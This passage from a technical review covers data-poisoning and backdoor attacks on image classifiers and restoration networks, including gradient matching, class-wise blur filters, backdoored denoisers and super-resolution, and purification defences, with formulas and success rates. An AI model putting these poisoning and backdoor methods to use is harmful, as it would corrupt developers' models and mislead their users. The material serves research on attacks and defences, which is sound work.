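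If the attacker could put the target picture $t$ into the training set under the wrong label $c'$, each training step would move the weights in a direction that makes the mistake more likely. He can't do that, so he perturbs correctly labelled pictures until they push the weights in nearly the same direction. The objective is

$$\min_{\|n_i\|_\infty\leq b}\; 1-\frac{\langle G_t,\,G_p\rangle}{\|G_t\|\,\|G_p\|}$$

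$$\text{where}\quad G_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(t),c'\big) \quad\text{and}\quad G_p=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+n_i),c_i\big)$$

$G_t$ is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and $G_p$ is the gradient from the poisons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the poisons changes the target's loss for the wrong label by about $-\eta\langle G_t, G_p\rangle$, so as long as the cosine is positive, ordinary training makes the model more likely to give the target that label.

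Geiping and colleagues prove that training with small enough steps leads to a point where this loss stops falling, provided that the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned with $G_t$. The attacker can arrange this alignment only for one set of weights, those of a network he has already trained. In their measurements, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase of training on clean data.

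The attack also has to work when the developer randomly crops and flips the training images. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the noise limited to 16 levels, it succeeded every time without crops and flips. The success rate fell to 32.5% when the developer used them, but rose to 91.25% when the attacker simulated them while computing the noise.

In the main result, on ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the pictures by at most eight levels made a newly trained ResNet-18 misread the chosen picture 80% of the time. Computing the noise took less than four hours on one graphics processor. An experiment usually averages over only ten random targets, so the true rate could be quite different. The attack was much weaker against a commercial training service whose workings the researchers couldn't see. Even with changes of up to 32 levels, the wrong label came first in only one run out of five, although it was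 among the model's top five guesses in every run.

| Attack | Pictures altered or added | Share of the training set | Share of the class they belong to | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended static, wrong labels (Chen and colleagues) | 115 | 0.02% | about 20% | 97% |
| Sine wave, correct labels (Barni and colleagues) | about 200 | 1.25% | 20% | 26–93% |
| Feature collision, all layers trained (Shafahi and colleagues) | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | about 60% |
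| Gradient matching on ImageNet (Geiping and colleagues) | about 640 | 0.05% | about 50% | 80% |

Researchers usually report the poisons as a share of the whole training set, which makes some of these attacks sound easier than they are. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, and all the poisons in gradient matching come from the class the attacker wants the model to name. Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet therefore means poisoning about half of that class. In the face collection, an average person had fewer than 470 pictures, and 115 poisons would make up about a fifth of the target's folder. A person who posts a few photographs doesn't control that much of a class, though someone who supplies a rare class might.

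All of these networks are from 2020 or earlier, so the table records which methods first worked but can't be used to estimate how likely they are to work against a current model.

### Radioactive data

An owner can use the same mechanism to find out whether somebody trained a model on her pictures. Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each class its own faint mark, which a network can learn as a weak shortcut to the label. They call the marked pictures radioactive data, after the tracers used in medicine. An ordinary watermark wouldn't work, because a network ignores any mark that doesn't help it predict the label.

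For each class they choose a random direction $u$ in the feature space of a network they already have. They then change the pixels of a picture $x$ to get the marked version $\tilde{x}$, minimising

$$-\big(g(\tilde{x})-g(x)\big)^{\top}u \;+\; \lambda_1\|\tilde{x}-x\| \;+\; \lambda_2\|g(\tilde{x})-g(x)\|$$

The first term pushes the features along $u$, and the other two keep the picture and its features close to the originals. The marks are fainter than most of the noise described so far. At the reported image quality, a pixel value typically changes by about two levels.

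To test a suspect model, the owner looks at its last layer, which holds one list of weights for each class. If the model trained on marked dogs, the weights for "dog" should point slightly towards the dog direction $u$. In a model trained without the marks, $u$ is unrelated to the weights, so the cosine between them averages zero with a variance of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. For a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 would arise by chance about three times in a million. The test pools the evidence from all classes, so it can detect the marks from a slight alignment in each of 1,000 classes.

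A newly trained network arranges its features differently from the one used to make the marks, so the owner first has to align the two sets of features. Sablayrolles and colleagues do this by running clean pictures through both networks and fitting a linear map from one set to the other.

When 1% of ImageNet was marked, a test detected the marks in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with a p-value of about $10^{-4}$, meaning that a model trained without marked data would give a result at least this strong about once in 10,000 tests. Marking the data didn't noticeably change accuracy. The test also detected the marks in other kinds of network, though less clearly in VGG-16, where marking 1% gave a p-value of about 0.007. Two public models that had not trained on marked data gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, which are not significant evidence of marks.

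Random cropping during training strengthened the signal, even though it often weakens noise. With 2% of the pictures marked, the p-value was about $10^{-13}$ with random crops and 0.02 with centre crops. The researchers suspect that random cropping makes the data look more varied while the mark stays the same in every crop.

These results require access to the model's weights. An owner who can see only the model's loss on each picture can compare the loss on marked pictures with the loss on clean ones. Sablayrolles and colleagues could detect the marks this way only when about 20% of the training set carried them, and even then the difference in loss was close to zero. If the model outputs its full list of probabilities, the owner can train a copy on those outputs and test the copy's weights, which lowered the share of marked pictures needed to 2%.

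The marks survive when the developer doesn't know about them, but Sablayrolles and colleagues warn that a developer who does could probably find the marked directions by analysing the features. *Mendata* (2023), a method for purifying training data, includes radioactive data among its targets. The idea has since spread to text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that training a model on a language model's statistically watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the newly trained model.

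### Staying undetected and surviving repair

An attacker can make a backdoor more reliable by altering more pictures or using a stronger pattern, but both make it easier to find. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that researchers had overrated poisoning by studying separately whether a backdoor survives repair and whether it escapes detection. A backdoor made with too many poisoned pictures survives repair but is easier to detect, and a developer who finds it can discard the model. If the attacker poisons too few, the backdoor goes unnoticed, but a developer who repairs every model as a precaution still removes it.

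They measure a defence by playing out the whole process. The attacker poisons some pictures, the developer filters the data, trains and repairs the model, and the defence then scores

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attack}}\big]$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on clean pictures and $A_{\text{attack}}$ the success rate of the trigger. A repaired model with 92% accuracy and a trigger that works 5% of the time scores 0.87. A backdoored one at 94% and 99% scores −0.05, so giving up two points of accuracy is well worth it.

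Their repair method uses a small set of trusted pictures to train the model to keep its predictions on them while making its internal features as different as possible from those of a frozen copy. This should destroy any link between the trigger and the target class. To detect a backdoor, they compare the suspect model with its repaired version and look for patterns that strongly affect only the suspect model. They report that these defences stopped all six attacks they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They used 500 trusted pictures for CIFAR-10 (1% of it) and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5%), which is a lot to check by hand.

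Retraining on clean data often works too. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues planted four kinds of trigger, including a faint sine wave, in three kinds of network. They relabelled the poisoned pictures, which made up 10% of the target class. Some combinations of trigger and network succeeded more than 60% of the time. The choice of trigger hardly affected the model's accuracy, so accuracy figures wouldn't have exposed the attacks. A few more passes over clean data removed most of the effect without making the model less accurate, though one network still responded to a black square nearly 20% of the time. The clean data was a quarter the size of the poisoned set, so this remedy is only practical for developers who have many trusted pictures.

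It's less clear that the trade-off applies to gradient matching. Lukas and Kerschbaum study backdoors, and their detector looks for a trigger, which a targeted attack doesn't have. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were spread among the clean pictures in feature space, so outlier filters did little better than guessing. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the training steps to limit the influence of any one picture, did weaken the attack, but getting its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

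People other than the original attacker may also be able to use a backdoor. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) put a denoiser in front of a poisoned model, ran many noisy copies of each picture through both and took the most common answer. A model smoothed in this way no longer reacts to tiny changes, so a program that tries to change its answer has to make visible changes to the picture. In poisoned models, these changes often contained coloured spots resembling the trigger. A person could cut out such a spot, paste it onto other pictures and control the model about as well as the original attacker, or better.

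Sun and colleagues tested only triggers confined to a small patch, and when the patch was random noise, the spots bore little relation to the patch's colours. A noise trigger may therefore be harder for an outsider to reconstruct than a coloured patch. But an outsider would not need to reconstruct the trigger for the ImageNet backdoor, because it responded to any Gaussian noise.

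## Manipulating images through the denoiser

An attacker can also alter an image by filtering it instead of adding a pattern to it. A filter that blurs, sharpens or denoises changes how each pixel mixes with its neighbours, so the result may look like ordinary image processing. Even a denoiser used without malicious intent leaves traces, and these can reveal an image's class if the developer uses a different denoiser for each class. Two availability attacks, CUDA and Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, deliberately filter each class differently.

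### A different blur for each class

Sadasivan and co-workers introduced CUDA (Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset) in 2023. It draws one random filter for each class and applies it to every picture in that class. As Huang, Styborski and colleagues describe it, the filter is a square grid of weights, 3 × 3 for CIFAR-10 and 9 × 9 for ImageNet. CUDA sets one weight, in a random position, to 1 and draws the others at random, between 0 and 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and between 0 and 0.06 for ImageNet. To apply the filter, it centres the grid on each pixel, multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights, and adds up the products.

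The weight of 1 copies the picture, slightly shifted unless the 1 is in the centre of the grid. The other weights add fainter copies with other shifts, which together look like blur. On average, these other weights make up more than half of the total weight in a CIFAR-10 filter and more than two thirds in an ImageNet filter.

The change depends on the picture's own detail. CUDA's filter hardly alters a clear sky, apart from its overall brightness, but at a sharp edge it can change a pixel value by far more than the usual perturbation budget of eight levels. The advantage is that averaging all the pictures of a class doesn't directly expose the filter, as it would a pattern added to each picture.

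In Huang, Styborski and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 21.89% clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.86% when trained on unaltered images. One of the two reasons they give is that a training step calculated from blurred images is not the best step for clean images. This is true of almost any change to the training set, including harmless random noise, so it can't explain the size of the drop.

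Their other reason comes from following a single training step in the network's first layer, where what the layer learns from one class reaches another class through a combination of the two classes' filters. Within one class, the two 1s coincide and the information stays in place, but between two classes with 9 × 9 filters, they coincide only once in 81 times, and otherwise the information is displaced. The network therefore learns each class largely in terms of that class's own blur.

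Displacement can't be the full explanation on CIFAR-10, though. A 3 × 3 filter shifts the picture by at most one pixel, and the random crops used in training already shift it by up to four. Cropping doesn't change the spacing between the picture and its faint copies, which a convolutional network can probably detect in the same way it detects the rule in autoregressive noise.

A larger filter makes CUDA stronger, but it also visibly blurs the pictures, which would deter someone who wants to show photographs or artwork online.

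### Repairing the blur imperfectly

Huang, Styborski and colleagues designed Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP) to recover most of the lost sharpness. It has three steps.

1. The program blurs every picture in class $c$ with that class's CUDA filter, $R_c$.
2. It looks for the single filter that best turns these blurred pictures back into the originals.
3. It combines the blurring and the repairing filter into one and applies the result to the original pictures.

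The second step is an ordinary least-squares fit. For every pixel $j$ of every picture $i$, the program takes the blurred patch $\eta_{ij}$ around it and the original value $x_{ij}$, and chooses the weights $\alpha_c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_j \big(x_{ij} - \alpha_c^{\top}\eta_{ij}\big)^2$$

The repairing filter is too small to undo the blur perfectly. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel in a row with a mix of 70% of that pixel and 30% of its right-hand neighbour. A repairing filter with three weights could apply 1.43, −0.61 and 0.26 to a blurred pixel and the next two on its right. The contributions from the two nearest neighbours would cancel, leaving the original pixel plus about 8% of the one three places to its right. Least squares would choose slightly different weights, but it couldn't remove the remainder either. If another class's blur mixed in the left-hand neighbour instead,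 the remainder would come from the left.

With 9 × 9 filters, each repaired pixel depends on 17 × 17 original pixels. An exact repair would have to adjust only 81 weights so that the right pixel gets a weight of one and the other 288 get zero. Huang, Styborski and colleagues prove that an exact repair is impossible under a mild condition on the blur. The remaining error is mostly fine detail, whereas CUDA mainly leaves coarse blur.

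They measured how close the pictures were to the originals with structural similarity (SSIM):

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+k_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+k_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+k_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+k_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of each picture, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two pictures, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Two identical pictures score 1. The table also gives BRISQUE, which measures how natural a picture looks without comparing it to the original. Lower BRISQUE scores are better.

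| | Unaltered | CUDA | IRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 93.86% | 21.89% | 10.39% |
| Clean test accuracy, ImageNet (100 classes) | 77.66% | 6.10% | 1.98% |
| SSIM, ImageNet (100 classes) | 1 | 0.561 | 0.775 |
| BRISQUE, ImageNet (100 classes) | 16.6 | 29.6 | 17.3 |

IRP damages the trained network more than CUDA does and distorts the picture less. IRP's combined filter is larger than CUDA's, so Huang, Styborski and colleagues also tried two other filters of the same size as IRP's, one that blurred twice and one that blurred and then sharpened at random. Neither matched IRP, which suggests that the fitted repair matters, not just the size.

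An SSIM of 0.775 still indicates a considerable change. Huang, Styborski and colleagues compared image quality only with CUDA, so the figures don't show how IRP pictures compare with those carrying ordinary perturbations. Under standard training on CIFAR-10, IRP was also hardly stronger than autoregressive noise, which lowered accuracy to 10.95%. IRP's advantage was larger against countermeasures and in self-supervised training. The comparison is probably older than its 2026 date, since the newest works it cites are from 2024, and it omits later rivals such as PIL.

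These experiments make it more plausible that a network would rely on the traces of different denoisers, as in the example of separate denoisers for faces and streets. They don't prove that it would, because an honest developer wouldn't blur the pictures first, and the traces of two good denoisers may be much fainter.

### A filter for every pixel

*Pasadena* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate filter for each pixel of a single image, whereas CUDA and IRP apply one filter to a whole class. Pasadena's filters are meant to remove noise from the image and make a classifier mislabel it.

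They start from a kernel prediction network, a denoiser that looks at a noisy picture and works out a small set of weights for each pixel. The weights may average over a wide area of sky but only along the direction of an edge. Pasadena keeps these denoising weights $d$ and adds a second set, the adversarial weights $a$. With $y$ for the noisy picture, the value of pixel $p$ in the output is

$$\hat{x}_p=\sum_{q}\, y_q\,\big(M_p\,a_{pq}+(1-M_p)\,d_{pq}\big)$$

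where $q$ runs over the pixels near $p$. The weight map $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets the balance between the two goals. At 0 the program only denoises the pixel, and at 1 it uses only the adversarial weights.

The program starts with $a$ equal to $d$ and then adjusts it to increase

$$0.9\;\ell\big(f(\hat{x}),\,c\big)\;-\;0.1\,\|a-d\|$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $c$ the label it gave the noisy picture. The first term rewards a wrong answer, and the second keeps the adversarial weights close to those of an honest denoiser. The program takes at most ten steps and stops as soon as the label changes.

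If the program could choose the weight map freely, it would choose whatever fooled the classifier best and stop denoising much of the picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore tie the map to edges, which cover few pixels but carry much of what identifies an object. An edge-detection network produces several edge maps $E_i$, from fine to coarse, and the program adjusts only how much each of them counts:

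$$M_p=\text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i E_{i,p}-\tau\Big)$$

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and raising the threshold $\tau$ weakens the attack. In one example, the program changed a panda mainly along the boundaries between its black and white fur, and the classifier called it a bobtail, a breed of sheepdog. (Taken literally, the formula gives even a pixel far from any edge a value between 0.34 and 0.49 at the thresholds tested, so the adversarial weights would have some effect everywhere.)

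To test the method, Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise of about 25 levels to ImageNet-style photographs. They also used smaller pictures that already contained shot noise.

| Test | Success on the model used to compute the filter | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ordinary ImageNet classifiers | 99.6–100% | 73–87% |
| Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 98.5% | 51–55% |
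| Moderate shot noise, ResNet-101 | 74.8% | 25.5% |

In the second row, the "other models" are ordinary classifiers. Cheng and colleagues computed the filters on these and then tested the images on the adversarially trained classifier.

The high success rates on other models come with much lower image quality. The settings used for the first row gave an SSIM of only about 0.4, roughly the same as for noisy pictures with adversarial noise added on top, so by that measure the pictures were no real improvement on their noisy originals. With milder settings, Pasadena reached an SSIM of about 0.6 and still fooled the model used for the calculation every time.

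The shot-noise test gives clearer evidence that one filter can both denoise an image and fool a classifier. SSIM rose from 0.735 to 0.790 while ResNet-101 misclassified three quarters of the pictures, but only a quarter of them also fooled another network. It is evidently much easier to fool a known classifier with a restored picture than an unknown one.

As an alternative to Pasadena, Cheng and colleagues denoised images with the same denoiser and then added a perturbation using Carlini and Wagner's attack. The resulting pictures looked better than Pasadena's and fooled the known model 99 to 100% of the time, but they fooled other models only about half the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Pasadena transfers better to other models because it mixes neighbouring pixels, which disturbs a network's higher-level features more than changing each pixel separately does.

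The method doesn't need a sophisticated denoiser. With a Gaussian blur and a classical edge detector, it still fooled the known model almost every time and other models 64 to 75% of the time. It needs a classifier to test against and a new calculation for every picture, so it is more demanding than an ordinary denoising program.

### A denoiser with a hidden trigger

An attacker who distributes the denoiser can build the manipulation into it in advance. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a dishonest provider who trains a denoising network and offers it for download. The network denoises ordinary pictures properly, but when a picture contains the attacker's trigger, it returns a denoised picture with a perturbation added.

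The provider first computes a universal perturbation $u$, a single pattern that makes a classifier misclassify most images it is added to. A program goes through a small set of photographs, adding $u$ to each. If the classifier still recognises the photograph, the program finds the smallest further change that would move it into another class, adds that change to $u$, and cuts the result back to the permitted size.

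The trigger $t$ is a separate pattern of at most 15 levels, which the provider adds to the noisy picture before denoising. The provider then trains the denoiser $F$ on two goals at once:

$$\min_F\; \|F(y)-x\| \;+\; \|F(y+t)-(x+u)\|$$

The first term trains the network to turn a noisy picture $y$ into the clean picture $x$, and the second trains it to turn a noisy picture with the trigger into the clean picture plus $u$. When the gradients of the two terms conflict, the training program removes the part of the backdoor's gradient that works against denoising, so the network's normal quality hardly suffers.

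The provider doesn't need to know which classifier will receive the pictures. Jiang and colleagues computed $u$ on a ResNet-152, hid the backdoor in five denoisers, and tested the output on three other classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy after an honest denoiser | Accuracy after a backdoored denoiser, no trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71–72% | 70–72% | 72–73% |
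| VGG-19 | 64–65% | 63–65% | 81–86% |
| MobileNetV2 | 64–66% | 63–65% | 75–76% |

Someone who checked the denoiser by its effect on classification would see a loss of at most 1.4 percentage points. The attack may be a little weaker than the last column suggests, because the classifiers already misclassified about a third of ordinary denoised pictures, and some of these errors may count as successes. The attack succeeded 36 to 46% of the time against classifiers with adversarial training.

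Random noise made a poor trigger for some denoisers. Jiang and colleagues tried a fixed Gaussian pattern with a standard deviation of 20 levels, which would be hard to notice in a grainy photograph. With the denoiser MPRNet, the SSIM of ordinary denoised pictures fell from 0.91 to about 0.7. Perhaps the network couldn't easily preserve one noise pattern while removing similar ones. The trigger computed for the denoiser itself caused no such loss.

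Jiang and colleagues found that further training didn't remove the backdoor from a version of the denoiser that replaces any triggered picture with a fixed, unrelated one. After up to 50 more rounds on a set of clean pictures a tenth the size of the original training set, it still returned the fixed picture almost perfectly. A denoiser can get better at cleaning ordinary photographs without changing how it handles the trigger. Further training on clean pictures largely worked on Truong and colleagues' classifiers, although they used a larger share of clean data.

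### Poisoning a network that enlarges pictures

The provider in *I2I Backdoor* controls the denoiser's training, but an outsider can also hide a backdoor in a restoration network by poisoning its training data. In *BadSR* (2025), Guo, Wen and colleagues do this to super-resolution networks, which enlarge pictures and fill in the missing detail. Dataset builders could use such a network to enlarge small pictures to a common size.

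A super-resolution network trains on pairs of images, each pair containing a small and a large version of the same picture. The large version is the label, so an attacker who wants the network to produce something else has to change it. Simply replacing it with the desired picture reveals the attack, because the two images no longer match.

Guo and colleagues avoid this with the same idea as feature collision. With $x$ for the original large picture, $s$ for the picture whose features the attacker wants to plant, and $g$ for the features that a surrogate network computes, the poisoned large picture $p$ solves

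$$\min_{p}\;\|g(p)-g(s)\|^2\quad\text{where}\quad \|p-x\|\leq b$$

The picture stays close to the original, but to the surrogate it resembles $s$. The program adds a faint trigger to the small picture by searching for noise that increases the surrogate's reconstruction error but that a person would hardly notice. A network trained on enough of these pairs learns to add the features of $s$ whenever the trigger is present.

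Instead of choosing the pairs at random, Guo and colleagues calculate how strongly each poisoned pair would move the network's weights. They then pick an effective set with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines the best candidates. When they poisoned 5% of the training data, this raised the success rate from 50% to 68%. At 10%, the share they settled on, the success rate rose from 80% to 86%. They measured success with another network, which they trained to judge whether the planted features appeared in the output.

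Five backdoored networks then enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures for ordinary classifiers. The classifiers misclassified 67 to 79% of the pictures with the trigger. On pictures without it, their accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points lower than with networks without a backdoor, so this backdoor is somewhat easier to notice than the one in the denoisers.

The poisoned pairs are also less well hidden than Guo and colleagues suggest. They describe the altered large pictures as almost identical to the originals, but report an SSIM of 0.69 and an error equivalent to about nine levels for a typical pixel value, which is more than the maximum change the usual budget allows. The SSIM is still far better than the 0.10 they measured for the method in *I2I Backdoor*, which swaps in an unrelated picture.

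BadSR's output is also less convincing. Its enlarged pictures contain visible features of $s$, whereas a triggered picture that passes through Jiang and colleagues' denoiser is meant to differ from a properly cleaned one only by a perturbation. BadSR doesn't aim at any classifier, but these features are enough to mislead the classifiers.

### Noise aimed at an honest denoiser

Even if nobody has tampered with the denoiser, the person who supplies a picture can choose noise that the denoiser handles badly. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, start from a clean picture $x$ and a noisy version $y$, and use PGD to find a small extra perturbation $n$ that makes the denoised result as wrong as possible:

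$$\max_{n}\;\|F(y+n)-x\|$$

This attack, called denoising-PGD, hardly changes the strength and distribution of the noise, so a Gaussian denoiser should still be able to clean the picture. However, the attack lowered the quality of DnCNN's output by more than 4 decibels, which means about two and a half times the squared error, and left obvious artefacts.

Ning and colleagues found that the same pictures also defeated nearly all the other learned denoisers they tried, including some that estimate the noise level themselves and some that combine a network with a classical algorithm. They infer that these denoisers behave much alike on pictures close to the test images. This is likely because developers train them in much the same way. An attacker may therefore not need to know which denoiser a dataset's builder uses.

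BM3D, the classical method that stacks similar patches, showed some resistance. Ning and colleagues argue that classical methods use explicit rules about what a picture can contain, so they don't add features that break those rules. BM3D's steps may also help, since averaging patches weakens a perturbation that differs between them, and setting small coefficients to zero, a step that learned denoisers lack, removes many faint patterns.

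This resistance may be partly an artefact of the test. Denoising-PGD computes its noise from a network's gradients, and that noise may not be the worst for BM3D. A perturbation designed to disrupt BM3D's search for similar patches might do more damage.

Ning and colleagues measured image quality but not the images' effect on a recognition model. To create a shortcut, an attacker would have to compute noise that leaves different artefacts in each class.

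### Training on the output of a compromised network

The success rates for Pasadena, I2I Backdoor and BadSR all come from tests on already trained classifiers. Guo and colleagues discuss using a backdoored network to enhance datasets for later tasks, but they also tested its output on pretrained classifiers. None of the three works trains a recognition model on the manipulated pictures, so their success rates don't measure how well data poisoning would work.

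Pasadena resembles error-maximising noise, which poisoned training data poorly when PGD ran for only 20 steps per image. Pasadena takes at most ten steps and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, so it would probably need more steps to poison a training set.

The backdoored denoiser adds the same pattern $u$ to every triggered picture. If the trigger were equally common in all classes, $u$ wouldn't help a new network predict the label. If an attacker put the trigger only on pictures of dogs, the denoiser would add $u$ only to those pictures, and $u$ would become a shortcut to the dog label. If only a small share of the dog pictures carried $u$, it could act as a backdoor trigger even though the labels are correct, like the stripes on Barni and colleagues' traffic signs. A developer who inspected the uploaded files would be looking at $t$ rather than the pattern $u$ that the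 model would learn.

A malicious denoiser might not need a trigger. It could recognise the object in each noisy picture and add a faint pattern for that class. The pattern could make the label much easier to predict, even though it would add no new information about the label. The generator in DeepConfuse already produces perturbations that ruin a classifier's training, so building such a generator into a denoiser seems feasible.

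Image generators pose a similar problem when developers use them to make synthetic training pictures. Jiang et al. list several backdoor attacks on generators. Salem et al. and Rawat et al. attacked generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. They changed the training so that an input containing a trigger produces a picture the attacker chose. Chou et al. and Chen et al. planted backdoors in diffusion models by altering the diffusion process. Jin and Li attacked a medical image generator that several parties train together.

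Jiang and colleagues describe these attacks as ways to control the generator's own output. To poison a recognition model, the generator would have to put a consistent pattern into the pictures of one class. A developer who generates pictures of dogs usually labels them "dog", so the poisoned pictures would have correct labels without further work by the attacker.

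## Denoising as a way to remove the manipulation

A developer who suspects that someone has altered her training pictures can try to remove the noise before training, which researchers call purification. She usually doesn't know what kind of noise the pictures contain, or whether they contain any. The process must weaken the noise more than it weakens the picture, so each countermeasure relies on some difference between the two, such as the noise's small size or fine grain, and doesn't remove noise that lacks that difference.

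### Compression and greyscale

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) uses two simple operations, greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, so noise that raises red and lowers green largely cancels out. JPEG compression removes faint detail. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. At a quality setting of 10 out of 100, the steps for brightness are at least 50. A random pattern of plus or minus eight levels in each colour adds only about 5 to the strength of a typical wave, so the compression rounds the noise to zero wherever the picture has little detail of its own.

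Greyscale conversion and JPEG compression raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to an average of 81.73% across 12 kinds of noise. Which one works better depends on the noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Greyscale raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimising noise to 89%, but left it at 21% with error-maximising noise. JPEG raised it to about 80% with both. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* attributes such differences to the surrogate model, which is trained only briefly for error-minimising noise but fully for error-maximising noise.

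A developer who doesn't know which noise she is dealing with can apply both operations. Huang, Styborski and colleagues did this in their CIFAR-10 comparison and also tried adversarial training.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Greyscale and JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.86% | 82.40% | 89.57% |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.53% | 82.12% | 89.31% |
| Error-maximising noise | 12.45% | 81.10% | 85.67% |
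| Autoregressive noise | 10.95% | 82.83% | 72.94% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 27.24% | 72.14% | 20.10% |
| CUDA (one blur per class) | 21.89% | 21.94% | 48.58% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 29.42% | 32.21% |

With error-minimising noise, a model trained on the compressed set reaches 82.12% accuracy, compared with 82.40% for one trained on compressed clean pictures. Almost all the remaining loss therefore comes from the compression itself, which nearly triples the errors of a model trained on clean data. A developer who compresses every collection as a precaution loses this accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the pictures. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the same treatment lowered a clean model's accuracy from 77.66% to 71.58%.

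JPEG compression fails against the two methods that filter the pictures. A filter changes both the strong and the faint waves in a block, and JPEG keeps the strong ones because they carry the object.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the stored pictures alone and changes how the network learns from them. At every step, a program computes fresh noise that raises the network's loss, and the network then trains on the picture with that noise added:

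$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\leq r}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+n_i+a_i),\,c_i\big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the noise already in the picture, $a_i$ is the noise that the developer adds, and $r$ is her own limit.

Suppose every dog picture carries the same pattern of plus or minus eight levels. If $r$ is four levels, the program can subtract half of the pattern from the dog pictures and add half to the cat pictures, so that both carry it at the same strength. A network that relies on the pattern now makes mistakes, and it can lower its loss only by learning what the animals look like.

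Huang, Styborski and colleagues used this limit of four levels. Their network reached 89.31% accuracy with error-minimising noise, about 7 points more than with compression and a quarter of a point less than the same training achieves on unaltered pictures. But they computed the added noise in ten PGD steps, so each update takes about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. The finished model is also about 4 points worse on a clean collection.

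The one-pixel shortcut still works because the developer's four levels can't hide a change of up to 255. Compression was much more effective against it, at 72.14%.

### Projecting out the pattern

A cheaper method exploits the fact that most of these perturbations are linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues first train a linear classifier on the perturbed pictures for 20 passes. It learns one list of 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes, and if every dog carries the same pattern, the weights for "dog" come to resemble that pattern. The program then finds a set of perpendicular directions $Q$ that span the ten lists and removes everything that lies along them:

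$$X_{\text{clean}} = (I - QQ^\top)\,X$$

Each column of $X$ is a picture. The method removes 10 of each picture's 3,072 dimensions and trains the network on what remains. The only extra computation is training one linear classifier, which takes far less than adversarial training. When the method is applied to unmanipulated pictures, the model's accuracy drops from 94.37% to 90.16%.

| Noise | No countermeasure | Projection | Adversarial training (limit of eight levels) |
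|---|---|---|---|
| One random pattern per class | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 89.98% | 85.56% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 87.94% | 11.77% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
| Error-maximising | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% | 84.09% |

The method works very well when all the pictures in a class share one pattern and badly when each picture has its own. It fails on error-maximising noise, even though a linear classifier can separate that noise perfectly on its own. The developer has only the perturbed pictures, so the classifier she fits to them learns a mixture of noise and real image content. Ten directions may also be too few for noise that differs from picture to picture.

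Combining two cues can defeat both countermeasures. When the images contained both a one-pixel shortcut and error-minimising noise, models reached 39.43% accuracy with projection and 12.22% with adversarial training.

### Rate-limited autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Yi Yu and co-workers proposed in 2024 to purify training sets with one whose code has a limited rate, meaning a limited number of bits. Training such a network balances two costs,

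$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,R$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt picture, $R$ is the length of the code and $\lambda$ sets the price of a bit.

When bits are scarce, an autoencoder uses them where they reduce the error most. On CIFAR-10, the overall brightness of the pictures varies with a standard deviation of about 5.5 (in units in which a full-strength dog pattern has a length of 1.74). A pattern carried by a tenth of the pictures adds a standard deviation of only about 0.5 along its own direction. Its variance is less than a hundredth of that of brightness, so a code with few bits leaves it out, along with much of the fine texture. JPEG works on a similar principle but always uses the same waves, whereas an autoencoder learns from the collection of pictures which patterns to keep.

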